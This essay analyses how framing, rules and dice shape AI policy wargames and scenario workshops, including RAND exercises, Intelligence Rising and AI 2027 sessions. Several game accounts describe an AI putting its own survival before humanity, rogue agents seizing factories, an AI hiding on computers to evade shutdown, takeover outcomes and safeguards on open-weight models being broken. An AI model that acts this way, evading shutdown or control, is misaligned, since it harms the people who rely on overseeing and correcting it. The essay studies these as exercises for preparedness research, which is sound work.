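| Viral Uplift | The accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic; states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | 10 | Watch for biological threats and give early warning; monitor the spread of weapons; strengthen intelligence |
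| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | Advanced AI severely disrupts the economy | 26 | Prepare for job losses that could overwhelm safety nets |

The crises themselves explain most of the differences in the last column. People facing a pandemic want to detect viruses, and people facing mass unemployment worry about safety nets. Participants immune to framing and anchoring would probably have produced a similar table.

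Players in Two Moonshots wanted the government to be able to check technical claims about AI, and players in Robot Insurgency wanted it to be able to analyse an AI model at short notice. Both groups also wanted better ways of working with AI companies. The openings, a Chinese research programme and a cyberattack, have little in common, so neither can fully explain why the players wanted similar things. The format might explain it, because in both exercises RAND gave officials incomplete information about a technology that companies understood better, then recorded what the officials felt they lacked. Players in the role of company executives might have asked for something else.

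Two Moonshots also shows how far people can disagree after the same opening. According to Predd and colleagues, participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants' definitions of AGI also affected how much time they thought the government had. People who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

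The political-conflict frame set the main subject of the argument without determining the answer. If the session had opened with a dangerous malfunction in an American model, the same people might have argued about whether to switch it off, with China as a secondary concern.

The players also questioned the briefing, discussing whether China could really reach AGI in 12 months and whether the American company's claim was true. Questioning the briefing gives some protection against a misleading opening, but the psychological experiments suggest that people can doubt a number and still keep their own estimates too close to it. RAND would have to give some groups a different deadline to find out whether the 12-month figure had this effect.

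Viral Uplift is harder to classify. RAND describes it as a scenario about misusing AI models to create biological threats, but its pandemic begins with an accident. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues report that the 119 participants debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on dangerous actors, and when the United States should escalate or threaten to. Deterrence makes sense against a government that might use a virus as a weapon, but it does little to prevent a leak. If the briefing had included only the leak, participants might have said more about laboratory safety. Because the scenario combined the accident with an arms race, we can't tell from the results how much each shaped the discussion.

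### A cyberattack with no known culprit

Robot Insurgency is the most useful scenario for studying starting frames, because the explanation of the crisis changes midway through the session. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

In turn 1 the players learn of a huge cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players have to decide how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

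All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, and their preferred response depended heavily on the answer. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war that would call for a forceful response, one that would also pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work with China very quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread.

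Smith and colleagues report that players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The sharpest conflict is between the response to China and the other two, since a government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking for its help. A coalition against terrorists and a joint effort to contain an AI agent would be easier to reconcile. The most important question in turn 1 was therefore whether China was responsible, and a frame that made players slightly more or less suspicious of China could have greatly changed what they recommended.

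Players in every run wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks. That recommendation is a reasonable response to the scenario, but it also follows directly from the decision to withhold the culprit's identity. If the briefing had begun with a confirmed culprit, players would have had much less reason to ask for it. Smith and colleagues mention that future players might be able to trace the attack quickly. If those players chose a different top priority, we would learn how much the original one depended on the missing identity.

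The players were also uncertain about further attacks, which inclined them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. They wanted to shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down everything, but doubted that the government could do it. They had no good answer to which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's official list of critical sectors. This was a sensible shortcut in an emergency, but even experienced officials could overlook whatever the department had left out, just as the car mechanics gave too little weight to causes missing from a diagram.

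### One week later

Turn 2 takes place a week after the attack. The players hear that autonomous AI agents carried it out, have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

All four groups now said that international cooperation would be vital, including with China. They wanted the United States to set up a back channel, an unofficial line of communication, with China before any such crisis. They also wanted to strike back at the agents, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Some asked for an analysis of the agents' psychology, and some for rules of engagement against an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

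Ten of the first group's 14 members were senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere, nine of the third group's 12 were junior analysts, and all 11 members of the fourth were current or former government officials. The groups' agreement about China is therefore unlikely to reflect the habits of one profession.

The groups did not agree on everything or notice all the same things. Only two discussed how the public might react, and they couldn't settle whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines. All four recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one group noted that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed for it. Four runs are too few to show whether one participant happened to think of this or most groups would eventually reach it.

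### Did the first turn leave a mark?

At first sight, the groups' willingness to cooperate with China suggests that they were not lastingly anchored. An hour earlier, they had been discussing how the United States should respond to a Chinese act of war. If their first suspicions had still strongly influenced them, at least one group might have kept treating China mainly as the enemy.

But the scenario had given participants the answer. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, people had to work out an estimate. If the experimenters had announced the correct answer first, the number on the wheel would hardly have mattered, but that would not have shown that anchoring does not exist. A harder test would make the evidence in turn 2 ambiguous. For example, investigators might find code that could have come from a runaway agent or from Chinese hackers imitating one. RAND could then see whether groups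 that had suspected China in turn 1 interpreted the code differently from the others.

Turn 1 also did little to anchor the players to one explanation. In RAND's outline of that turn, the government is already considering military options against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents. The players had come to an exercise about AGI, and RAND had invited many of them because of their work on AI policy, so they would presumably have suspected an AI system even without a hint. Turn 2 therefore confirmed one of several suspicions they already had rather than overturning a settled belief.

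If turn 1 had a lasting influence, it may have come from describing the events as an attack. The briefing used that word when nobody knew the cause, and a week later the players were planning a counterattack. If the same events had opened with an AI company reporting that it had lost control of its agents, the players might have spent more time on the company's test records and on why the agents behaved as they did. But the agents had killed 26 people and were seizing factories, so the players had good reason to fight back regardless of the first briefing's wording.

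RAND could separate these explanations by starting some groups in turn 2, with all the facts but without the week of suspicion. If those groups recommended the same things as the others, turn 1 probably had little lasting effect. Swapping the turns would not work, because players would already know the culprit when they played turn 1.

The exercise is even less able to show how an early mistake limits later choices. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so turn 2 is much the same whatever the players recommended in turn 1. A real government that had spent the week sending warships towards Taiwan would find it much harder to ask China for help, even if every official had since changed their mind. Such path dependence through actions could do serious damage without any anchoring.

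### Responses that hold whatever the cause

Since so much depended on the culprit, players in turn 1 also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible. Their examples were strengthening cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

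A small calculation with invented numbers shows why such measures are attractive when a starting frame may have distorted people's judgement. Suppose that mobilising against China is worth 10 points if China is responsible and costs 10 points if it is not. A group that puts the probability of Chinese responsibility at 60 per cent expects a benefit of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points,

so it mobilises. A group that puts the probability at 40 per cent expects a loss of 2 points and does not. A briefing that shifts the estimate by 20 percentage points has reversed the decision.

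Now suppose the benefit of better defences for the power network, minus their cost, is 3 points if China is responsible, 2 if terrorists are and 4 if a rogue AI is. The expected benefit is then between 2 and 4 points no matter how a group divides its probability among the three, so the group can be badly wrong about who is responsible and still be right to strengthen the network.

In the invented blackout, likewise, a faster way for staff to regain manual control would have helped whether the cause was a faulty agent, a stolen password or a hostile neighbour, but publicly accusing the neighbour would have made sense only if the neighbour was involved.

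The calculation covers only the causes that somebody has thought of. If the real cause of the Los Angeles attack were a faulty update from a manufacturer, isolating data centres might delay the repair. A measure worth taking under every explanation may also not be the best use of a government's first 24 hours. Shutdowns have drawbacks too. Players asked for estimates of the social and economic side effects of emergency measures, and two groups discussed security and civil rights concerns when they considered building shutdown switches into many kinds of product.

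Above all, no-regret measures do not settle the hardest decision. The government in turn 1 could strengthen its defences and isolate its data centres, but it would still have to decide whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner.

A measure can also help in one crisis, whatever its cause, and be useless in another. The disease surveillance that players wanted in Viral Uplift would help detect an outbreak whether it began with a leak or an attack, but would do nothing about a cyberattack or mass unemployment. Smith and colleagues planned to compare results across scenarios to find capabilities that are useful in several kinds of crisis. Usefulness in several crises is a more demanding standard and a better basis for general advice about AI.

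### Criminals and a national champion

In 2026 RAND's European branch ran exercises in this format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, together with the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. The exercises drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

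The scenario opens with a misuse frame, in which criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In turn 2, a competing model appears with the same capabilities and few safety restrictions. It is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, and the government can no longer solve the problem through its influence over FlowGPT's developer.

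The issues that dominated the European discussions of the misuse scenario included when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis and how to manage a risk that officials could not measure independently. Officials also discussed how to deal with a company that the state had supported, since acting against it would mean admitting a failure of government and damaging a strategic asset. The other issues were open-weight models, the protection of infrastructure, cooperation with allies and the chance to use the crisis for lasting reforms. None of these issues was about finding or punishing the criminals, although players in a misuse scenario might be expected to concentrate on that, much as the players in the blackout would ask who had the contractor's password.

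The general type of frame was therefore a poor predictor of the discussion, and the government's specific relationship with the developer seems to have mattered more. If FlowGPT had belonged to a foreign company, the officials would have had no national champion to protect and might have been less reluctant to restrict it.

The officials' priorities for preparation also differed from those of the American players. They wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, because without such thresholds they had spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They wanted reviews of their countries' cyberdefences, independent experts to evaluate AI models, and practical warnings for the people and organisations most at risk. They also wanted international arrangements that could take effect quickly, and to use public funding and procurement as leverage to get better information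 from developers.

These priorities do not include tracing the attackers, the central concern in Robot Insurgency. The simplest explanation is that the European briefing had already identified the attackers as criminals. But other explanations are possible, because Shamir and colleagues worked with officials from other countries, a year later and with a different scenario. Participants on both sides of the Atlantic wanted independent technical expertise. This makes it a stronger candidate for a general priority than anything that only one scenario produced, although RAND also used much the same format on both sides, which could explain the agreement.

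The European scenario would suit an experiment on order better than Robot Insurgency does. The open-weight model adds to the problem without revealing that the first briefing was incomplete, so either model could come first. Half of the groups could begin with FlowGPT and the other half with its open-weight competitor. All groups would have dealt with both models by the end, so if those that began with FlowGPT put more emphasis on leverage over developers, that would be an effect of order. In the actual sessions FlowGPT came first. The final priorities include leverage over developers, but they might have done so in either order.

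### Reading one scenario as a guide to AI

The differences between these reports may not all come from the opening crisis, because the participants also differed in their jobs and, in some cases, their nationalities. In Robot Insurgency, RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is good practice for getting useful conversations, but it makes even runs of the same scenario slightly harder to compare. The economic games continued until May 2026, about a year after the Robot Insurgency sessions, and players may have learned a good deal about AI in between.

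RAND also writes the courses of action to suit each crisis, so a recommendation could come from the options players are given instead of the opening story. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players might receive complete playbooks to criticise. That would probably improve the playbooks, but players who start from a finished plan may be less likely to propose a completely different one.

A cleaner comparison would use one crisis with several openings, and would need far more than four runs. RAND could tell some groups that the Los Angeles attack was probably Chinese and others that it was probably the work of a runaway AI, then give every group the same further evidence and compare their final recommendations.

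The reports still serve their stated purpose, which Girven describes as preparedness, not prediction. Each describes what a government may lack if a particular kind of crisis occurs, and it would be a mistake to ignore that condition. Participants in Viral Uplift named biological surveillance and early warning as their highest-priority need, and a minister who read only that report might conclude that surveillance is the most important preparation for advanced AI. A colleague who had read only about Robot Insurgency would want to spend the money on tracing cyberattacks. To choose between these measures, the government would need to know how likely each crisis is and how much each measure would help, and the exercises were not designed to estimate either.

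More runs of the same scenario would not solve this. Shenk, Girven and colleagues report that players in nearly all of the 26 economic games warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers. This is good evidence that people worry about jobs when confronted with an economic crisis, but little evidence of how they would rank unemployment against a pandemic. Counting recommendations across the series would also be misleading. The four American reports cover 46 runs, more than half of them about the economy, so job losses could rank first just because RAND ran those games most often.

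## AI race games: assumptions built into roles and rules

In RAND's exercises, the second turn is much the same whatever the players decide in the first. In other AI exercises, as in board games, each decision changes what everybody faces next, so the players can reach an ending that nobody wrote. The designers still choose who takes part, what each side can do and how fast AI improves, and those choices may determine the ending before play begins, even if it looks like a discovery.

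One such game, Intelligence Rising, grew out of role-play sessions that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes the game on its *Intelligence Rising* web page as a way for decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions. But players can test only the assumptions that the rules leave open.

### How Intelligence Rising works

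*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) described an early version for eight players in four teams. Two teams played the governments of the United States and China, each with a president and a defence chief. The other two played Google's parent company Alphabet and the Chinese firm Tencent, each with a chief executive and the head of an AI laboratory.

Each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to its moves without knowing the others' choices. A team can take two policy actions, which may be anything the players think of, from opening a research centre in Africa to blockading Taiwan. It also divides its AI research capacity among projects. Teams can keep either kind of move secret. The facilitator works out what happens when all the moves take effect together.

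Research follows a technology tree, a diagram of which advances have to come before others. The later online version has two lanes, one for AI that understands language and the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New applications create "concerns", such as disinformation, which players can try to reduce. The game keeps scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, and for global stability. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but all the teams can lose together.

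The facilitator decides whether a policy action succeeds, sometimes with the help of dice. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argued that war game referees are dominant players who are wrongly assumed to be impartial, and that the usual methods give unreliable results on new problems with little experience or data. A race to build transformative AI is a new problem. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, sorts war games partly by how much the referees and the defined game system each contribute to a result. In Intelligence Rising, the game system largely determines research results, while policy results depend much more on the facilitator's idea of how the world works.

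### What three facilitators remembered

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Its evidence is mainly the recollections of three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who also helped design the game and co-wrote the paper.

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form about the main events, but forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators a summary of their own forms. The facilitators then separately listed what policymakers should know, what patterns had recurred and how their own views had changed, and worked together to sort their answers into groups. A phrase such as "in most games" therefore rests partly on memory,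 and people probably remember a nuclear war better than a quiet ending. Making separate lists first was sensible, but the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so similarities between their lists can't be treated as agreement between independent observers.

In 38 of the games, the players came from an existing group, such as a university course, a think tank or an AI company. The other five games took place at Effective Altruism conferences, where interest in AI risk is strong. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The players were therefore better informed than the general public, but many had probably heard of an AI race before playing. Most came from Europe and North America, so Westerners often played the Chinese government.

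### A finding that began as a rule

One of the study's five main messages for policymakers is that governments and the public will constantly be catching up with the effects of AI, unless they regulate its pace or invest in anticipating it. The message takes shape in several steps:

1. The designers knew that governments had been slow to regulate earlier technologies, such as cars and social media, and that private companies were leading AI research.
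2. They therefore built the game so that companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments act early.
3. During play, companies climb the technology tree, their new products bring concerns, and the concerns that nobody deals with lower global stability.
4. The facilitators notice that companies outpace governments in most games. In one example, stability falls from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.
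5. The facilitators tell policymakers that governments will struggle to keep up.

The games' conclusion is very close to the view of history their designers started with. That view may well be right, but 43 games built on it support it much less than 43 independent cases would. Anyone who counts both the historical record and the games as evidence counts some of the same evidence twice.

An example with invented numbers shows how a rule can produce this result almost by itself. Suppose research creates three concerns a turn, each policy action removes one, and a government uses one of its two actions each turn against its rival. Its backlog grows by two concerns a turn and reaches eight after four turns. A government that used both actions on concerns would still have a backlog of four. If the designers had set research to create only one concern a turn, neither government would have a backlog,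 and both would look competent.

The speed of progress matters in the same way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they made AI advance faster than their own median estimates so that players would consider the possibility of being surprised. A faster game also keeps world politics recognisable, because players don't have to guess who will govern China in 2060. By 2024 the accelerated timetable had proved more accurate than the designers expected. That is a good reason to keep it, but it was still an assumption built into the game.

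### What the players added

The rule about companies has an exception for governments that act early. Players seldom used it, even after watching the same cycle of products and problems several times. Some government teams were still working on misinformation when companies were close to transformative AI. Because the rules left players free to act earlier, their delay is some evidence about the players themselves.

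Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that government players often struggled to think of effective regulation. The rules may have contributed to this, because companies could look at the technology tree to see what to do next, while governments had to invent their policies from nothing. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on newer research into AI governance, but the study excludes the games that used it. Comparing games with and without the policy tree would show how much of the difficulty came from not having one.

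Several other patterns in the study also combine a rule or a ruling with a choice by the players.

| Reported pattern | What the rules or the facilitator supplied | What the players decided |
|---|---|---|
| American politics disrupts long-term plans | A US election every two turns, decided by a dice roll that takes events into account | How a new president behaves |
| China can nationalise AI companies more easily | Extra checks on American attempts, for example for opposition in Congress | Whether to try, and whether companies cooperate |
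| Agreements to slow down AI break down | In some games, a secret question to each party about whether it will defect | Whether to defect |
| The future depends on luck | A final dice roll, usually even when everyone has cooperated | How much safety work to do first |

The assumptions in the first two rows affect how China appears. The facilitators found it more consistent than the United States and better at coordinating its companies. They also write that over the years they became more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states, because this would be far better than a global catastrophe. But they reached this view partly by watching Western players portray a Chinese government that faced no elections and could take over companies with fewer checks. They may therefore have been influenced by assumptions they had helped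 build into the game.

Some behaviour did not come from the rules. The Chinese government and Tencent teams usually acted as one, and their players spent most turns around the same table, although the facilitators had presented them as separate teams and never told them to cooperate.

No team ever delayed the release of transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered a delay in almost every game and many of the players knew and cared about AI safety. The rules did not force this result, but the choice tended to come at the end of a four- or five-hour game, when a delay would have been an anticlimax and the team would not have to live with the consequences of releasing it. In some games, players did pause development before reaching that level, which often prevented a catastrophe. A facilitator could test whether the late refusals to delay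 reflect the approaching end of the game by keeping the number of turns secret and continuing for two more after the release.

The order of topics has a similar explanation, since the technology tree supplies the dangerous systems last. Early turns tended to be about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later turns about catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues see this as evidence that the game broadens players' perspectives. It may do so, but a group that began near the top of the tree might talk about catastrophe immediately and never discuss privacy.

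### A teaching tool and its lessons

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that, as both designers and facilitators, they were "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They recruited new facilitators through their professional networks, and the three facilitators in the study are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They would like other teams to develop and run their own AI games so that everyone can compare the results.

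The facilitators also describe the game as mainly a teaching tool, so it can be useful without producing new findings about AI races. A pilot can learn what to do when an engine fails by practising in a simulator, even though the instructor chose to make the engine fail. Similarly, a minister who has lost a simulated AI race may better understand why cybersecurity matters and how other people's goals can wreck a good plan. The facilitators saw large changes in players' beliefs, but they describe this as an impression and mention a separate study, already under way, that uses surveys and interviews.

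Avin and colleagues also cite research suggesting that role-play can predict decisions. People who acted out a conflict in groups predicted what the real parties did much more accurately than people who only imagined themselves in someone else's position. But in a 1961 experiment they cite, by Cyert, March and Starbuck, people who received the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on which role they played. A role can therefore act as a starting frame, and a player who spends an afternoon as the head of an AI company may leave with that company's view of regulation.

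Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they pointed out the game's accelerated timeline in every debriefing, so players knew about it, but readers of a news story about the game may not. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), an article about the game, used the words "What they found" to introduce the race between companies and the military action by governments that fall behind. A reader would reasonably take these as research results about AI companies and governments.

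### Starting nine months before superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise that starts at a much later point. It is based on the group's scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run the exercise more than 30 times, in sessions of about four hours with 8 to 14 people. Players have included AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists.

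The exercise opens in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that is better at programming than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project chose this moment because it considers everything after it much harder to predict, as governments will then start to consider extreme measures. This is a sensible place to hand over to the players. It also means that they inherit a race, a theft and very little time. (The scenario itself drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises, so the influence runs in both directions.)

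Most sessions end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Every session has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have a world war. The cyberattacks are hardly surprising, because the story opens with stolen software. Theft of AI technology was also very common in Intelligence Rising, but the agreement between the two games is weaker evidence than it looks, because both put the United States and China in competition for a technology that is worth stealing.

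*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer's LessWrong post about a third AI game, suggests that having only two states may presuppose conflict between them, and prefers a small community of powers with shifting alliances. There is a practical reason for leaving countries out, though. The game originally included the European Union, whose players apparently found little to do. The designers of Intelligence Rising had a similar experience with actors that could neither build advanced AI nor regulate it. But a game that gives power mainly to those who build or regulate AI will leave everyone else with little to do.

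The late start also excludes some solutions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognizing the problem early, building trust over years and finally agreeing a treaty with strict verification. A group that starts a few months before superintelligence doesn't have time for this. If its members conclude that only emergency measures work, their conclusion is correct for the time they had.

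### A cautious America and a cautious China

One player has described two sessions of this exercise with opposite outcomes. In the first, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the player expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one. It also refused to accept American dominance in AI, and the AIs won easily.

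The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. When it proposed a pause, China's alternative was to lose the race, so almost any deal that gave China a share of the benefits was attractive. China tried to make a counterproposal, but even an economic partner such as Brazil was afraid to oppose the Americans. When China wanted the pause, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and did not worry about an AI takeover.

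This argument is plausible, and one could make it without playing either session. The two sessions provide little evidence for it because they differed in more than which country was cautious. The AI's goals and the players' skill may also have differed. In the first session, the American role included leading a pause from the start, so the outcome depended heavily on the briefing.

The organisers thought China could have been bolder in the second session. One of them accepted that China's position was difficult but wanted to try again, with China pushing for a deal early on. China's player pointed out that the session had begun only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time to act. Both comments suggest that the defeat may reflect one group's choices and one starting date more than what a cautious China could achieve. More sessions would not show whether the starting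 date mattered unless some of them started earlier.

### Rolling dice for the AI's goals

Somebody also plays the AI in these exercises, but chance determines its goals. The AI researcher Steven Adler described rolling dice at the start of a session and getting an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival before the good of humanity. In the session with the cautious China, the organisers used a distribution that included goals that matched human wishes, goals that conflicted with them and mixtures of the two.

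This handles an unsettled question well, because the other players cannot assume that the AI is a villain, and over many sessions the organisers can see what happens under different goals. But according to Adler, the AI's abilities grow at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, with each half-hour round covering a few months. The game does not use dice to vary whether progress takes three years or thirty.

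The distinction matters for anyone who counts how often the AIs win. Let *q* be the chance that the dice produce hostile goals, *h* the chance of a takeover if they do, and *f* the chance if they do not. With fast progress, the expected share of sessions that end in a takeover is

*qh* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

With invented values of 0.5 for *q*, 0.8 for *h* and 0.1 for *f*, the share is 45 per cent. If the organisers change the dice so that *q* is 0.2, the share falls to 24 per cent, although the players are no better at controlling AI. The share therefore partly reflects the organisers' choice of dice. Comparing *h* with *f* would be more informative, since it shows how much the AI's goals matter when progress is fast. Sessions played at that pace cannot show how much those goals matter when progress is slow, however many are run.

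Players can sometimes resist the timetable. In one session, all the AIs had goals that conflicted with human wishes, and they refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them. In another, the American AI stopped working on new capabilities until people it trusted were in charge of the AI laboratories. Neither the dice nor the opening required these choices, and the organisers could hardly have planned them. Such surprises are probably the best argument for using human players, though one player's clever idea is not a forecast of what an AI would do.

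The ending can also depend on a judgement that nobody plays out. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a session in Washington in which an AI openly went rogue and the players shut it down around the world. The shutdown took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, so they lost. They may have been right, but that judgement came from what they already believed about superintelligence, and a group of sceptics could have made the same moves and declared victory.

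Outsiders cannot easily tell which results came from the rules, because the AI Futures Project had published little about them when it announced plans for an online version. One reader commenting on *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* complained about this lack of information. The project hopes that millions of people will eventually play online, with language models taking the other roles. The assumption about speed would then reach far more people than human facilitators could debrief.

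### The same game with chickens

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement played an animal-welfare version of the exercise in Warsaw. An animal-welfare organisation had first run the original unchanged, then written a new scenario. The new scenario kept the roles of governments and AI laboratories and added meat producers, alternative-protein companies, animal advocates, donors and the media. It opens in January 2029, with China introducing AI-run chicken farms at home and in parts of Africa.

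The new roles raised subjects that would probably never come up in a standard AI race game. Players argued about cheap protein for Africa, European import rules for chicken, and whether advocates should work with farming companies on measuring welfare. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until the company had AI that could replace them, and the US government then ordered their dismissal. This shifted the familiar question of who controls advanced AI to what happens to protest when companies no longer need their workers.

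In the first round the American team banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. The ban held back the American industry for the rest of the game, while other countries invested in alternative proteins for food security. The organisers called this a lock-in effect. The players' actions created this path dependence, which RAND's prewritten turns could not produce. Nobody played a second game with the same people and a later ban, so we can't tell how much the timing mattered.

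The ending changed much less than the topics did. Like the organisation's earlier animal-welfare game, the Warsaw session moved towards war between the United States and China, and animal welfare lost out to food security. The organisers concluded that standard campaigning may not work in a world of fast AI and international crisis. They could be right, since governments tend to neglect animal welfare in wartime. But they had adapted a game about a race between the same two powers and kept its fast AI progress. They also said that next time they would make players devote more of their actions to animals and fewer to the race. That would probably produce more discussion of animals, which would again be a result of the rules.

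## Scenario workshops: how the chosen uncertainties limit the futures considered

Participants in a scenario workshop write the endings themselves, without dice or opposing teams. But before they start, the organisers have to decide how the futures will differ from one another.

### Two axes and a story for each corner

In the most common method, a group lists the forces that could shape its subject, such as elections, energy prices or new inventions. It picks two that are important and hard to predict, and uses them as the axes of a grid. The group writes a story for each of the four combinations of extremes, then looks for policies that would help in all four and for early signs that one of the stories is coming true.

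This makes people think seriously about futures they don't expect, and four stories are few enough to remember. But most of the driving forces on the list never become an axis. A group with 25 forces could draw 300 different grids (25 × 24 ÷ 2) but draws only one. The other 23 forces appear in a story only if somebody thinks to include them.

The scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for policymakers and published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, are a good example. The web edition, *The future of AI*, arranges them by two variables. One is whether AI automates AI research and improves rapidly, or progress levels off and leaves narrower tools. The other is whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. Of the five core scenarios, Plateau and Big AI have gradual progress, while Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off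 have fast progress. Each scenario has two endings.

Some risks follow almost directly from these axes. If AI improves faster than people can check it, they may lose control of it, and if one company owns it, somebody has to restrain that company. Two of the five takeaways at the top of the web edition restate the axes as warnings that AI may accelerate its own progress and that it may centralise power.

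None of the axes represents misuse, so it can appear only through a scenario's events. In the Plateau scenario, a fictional company called FrontierAI bets on one enormous training run in 2027. In the first ending, "A bright winter", the run disappoints, investors pull out and people get used to cheap, moderately useful AI. In the second, "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, and a competitor soon releases a similar open-weight model with safeguards against harmful use. A research group breaks the safeguards that December. Criminals then use uncensored copies to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments, until the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of large models.

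Both endings belong in the same corner of the grid, although one is fairly pleasant and the other involves a crime wave. Someone who knew only that progress was gradual and development was decentralised could not say which to expect.

Suppose the Centre had kept the number of developers as one axis and made misuse the other:

| | One dominant developer | Several competing developers |
|---|---|---|
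| **Guardrails hold** | Comfortable dependence on one supplier | "A bright winter" |
| **Guardrails fail** | Criminals turn the system everybody relies on against its users | "Decentralised mayhem" |

The two Plateau endings are now in different corners, and the bottom left corner needs a story about what happens when hospitals, banks and ministries all depend on one compromised system. Policymakers who used this grid would probably recommend stronger guardrails and backup systems. The speed of progress would be a detail left to each writer, so loss of control might hardly come up.

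If political trust instead replaced the number of developers as an axis, the two corners with fast progress would resemble Diplomacy and Arms Race. One of the other two would need a full scenario about countries that distrust each other while AI improves only gradually. The Plateau scenario touches on this with a trade war between the United States and China, but by then policymakers no longer expect AI to give either side a decisive military advantage.

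The invented blackout could happen at any speed of progress and with any number of developers, so it doesn't belong in any particular part of the original grid. On the trust grid, it would fall in the low-trust half because of the neighbouring state's threat.

As with the headings in an investigation manual, this influence does not depend on the order in which anyone reads the stories.

### From 512 combinations to ten endings

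The Centre for Future Generations considered two axes too simple for building scenarios and used them only to present the results. It built the scenarios by morphological analysis, a method that lists every combination of several variables before selecting a few. The team began with 25 variables and kept nine that mattered for major decisions and were not mainly causes or effects of the others. Each became a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries or regions have a binding agreement that restricts AI development. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers.

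The team then discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It gives four examples of what it left out:

- AI has not automated AI research, and nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems share their developers' goals. The team thought alignment would matter less in such a future.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the American lead over China is less than a year, and there is no international agreement.
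- Powerful open-weight models are available, but nobody misuses them on a large scale.
- The United States and China are in an AI arms race, but AI has not automated AI research.

Applied literally, the first and last of these rules together leave five-eighths of the combinations, the second leaves seven-eighths and the third leaves three-quarters. The three fractions concern different parameters, so they can be multiplied:

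512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210.

Most of the remaining work therefore relied on judgement. The team grouped similar combinations until it had about ten main narratives. It had expected to end up with about that many from the start because it did not want to overwhelm readers.

The rule about open-weight models leaves out their harmless use. The team adopted this rule because misuse was more relevant to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable, not because they thought harmless use was unlikely. This is reasonable for emergency planning, but someone reading the scenarios to decide whether to allow powerful open-weight models would see much more of the case against them than the case for them.

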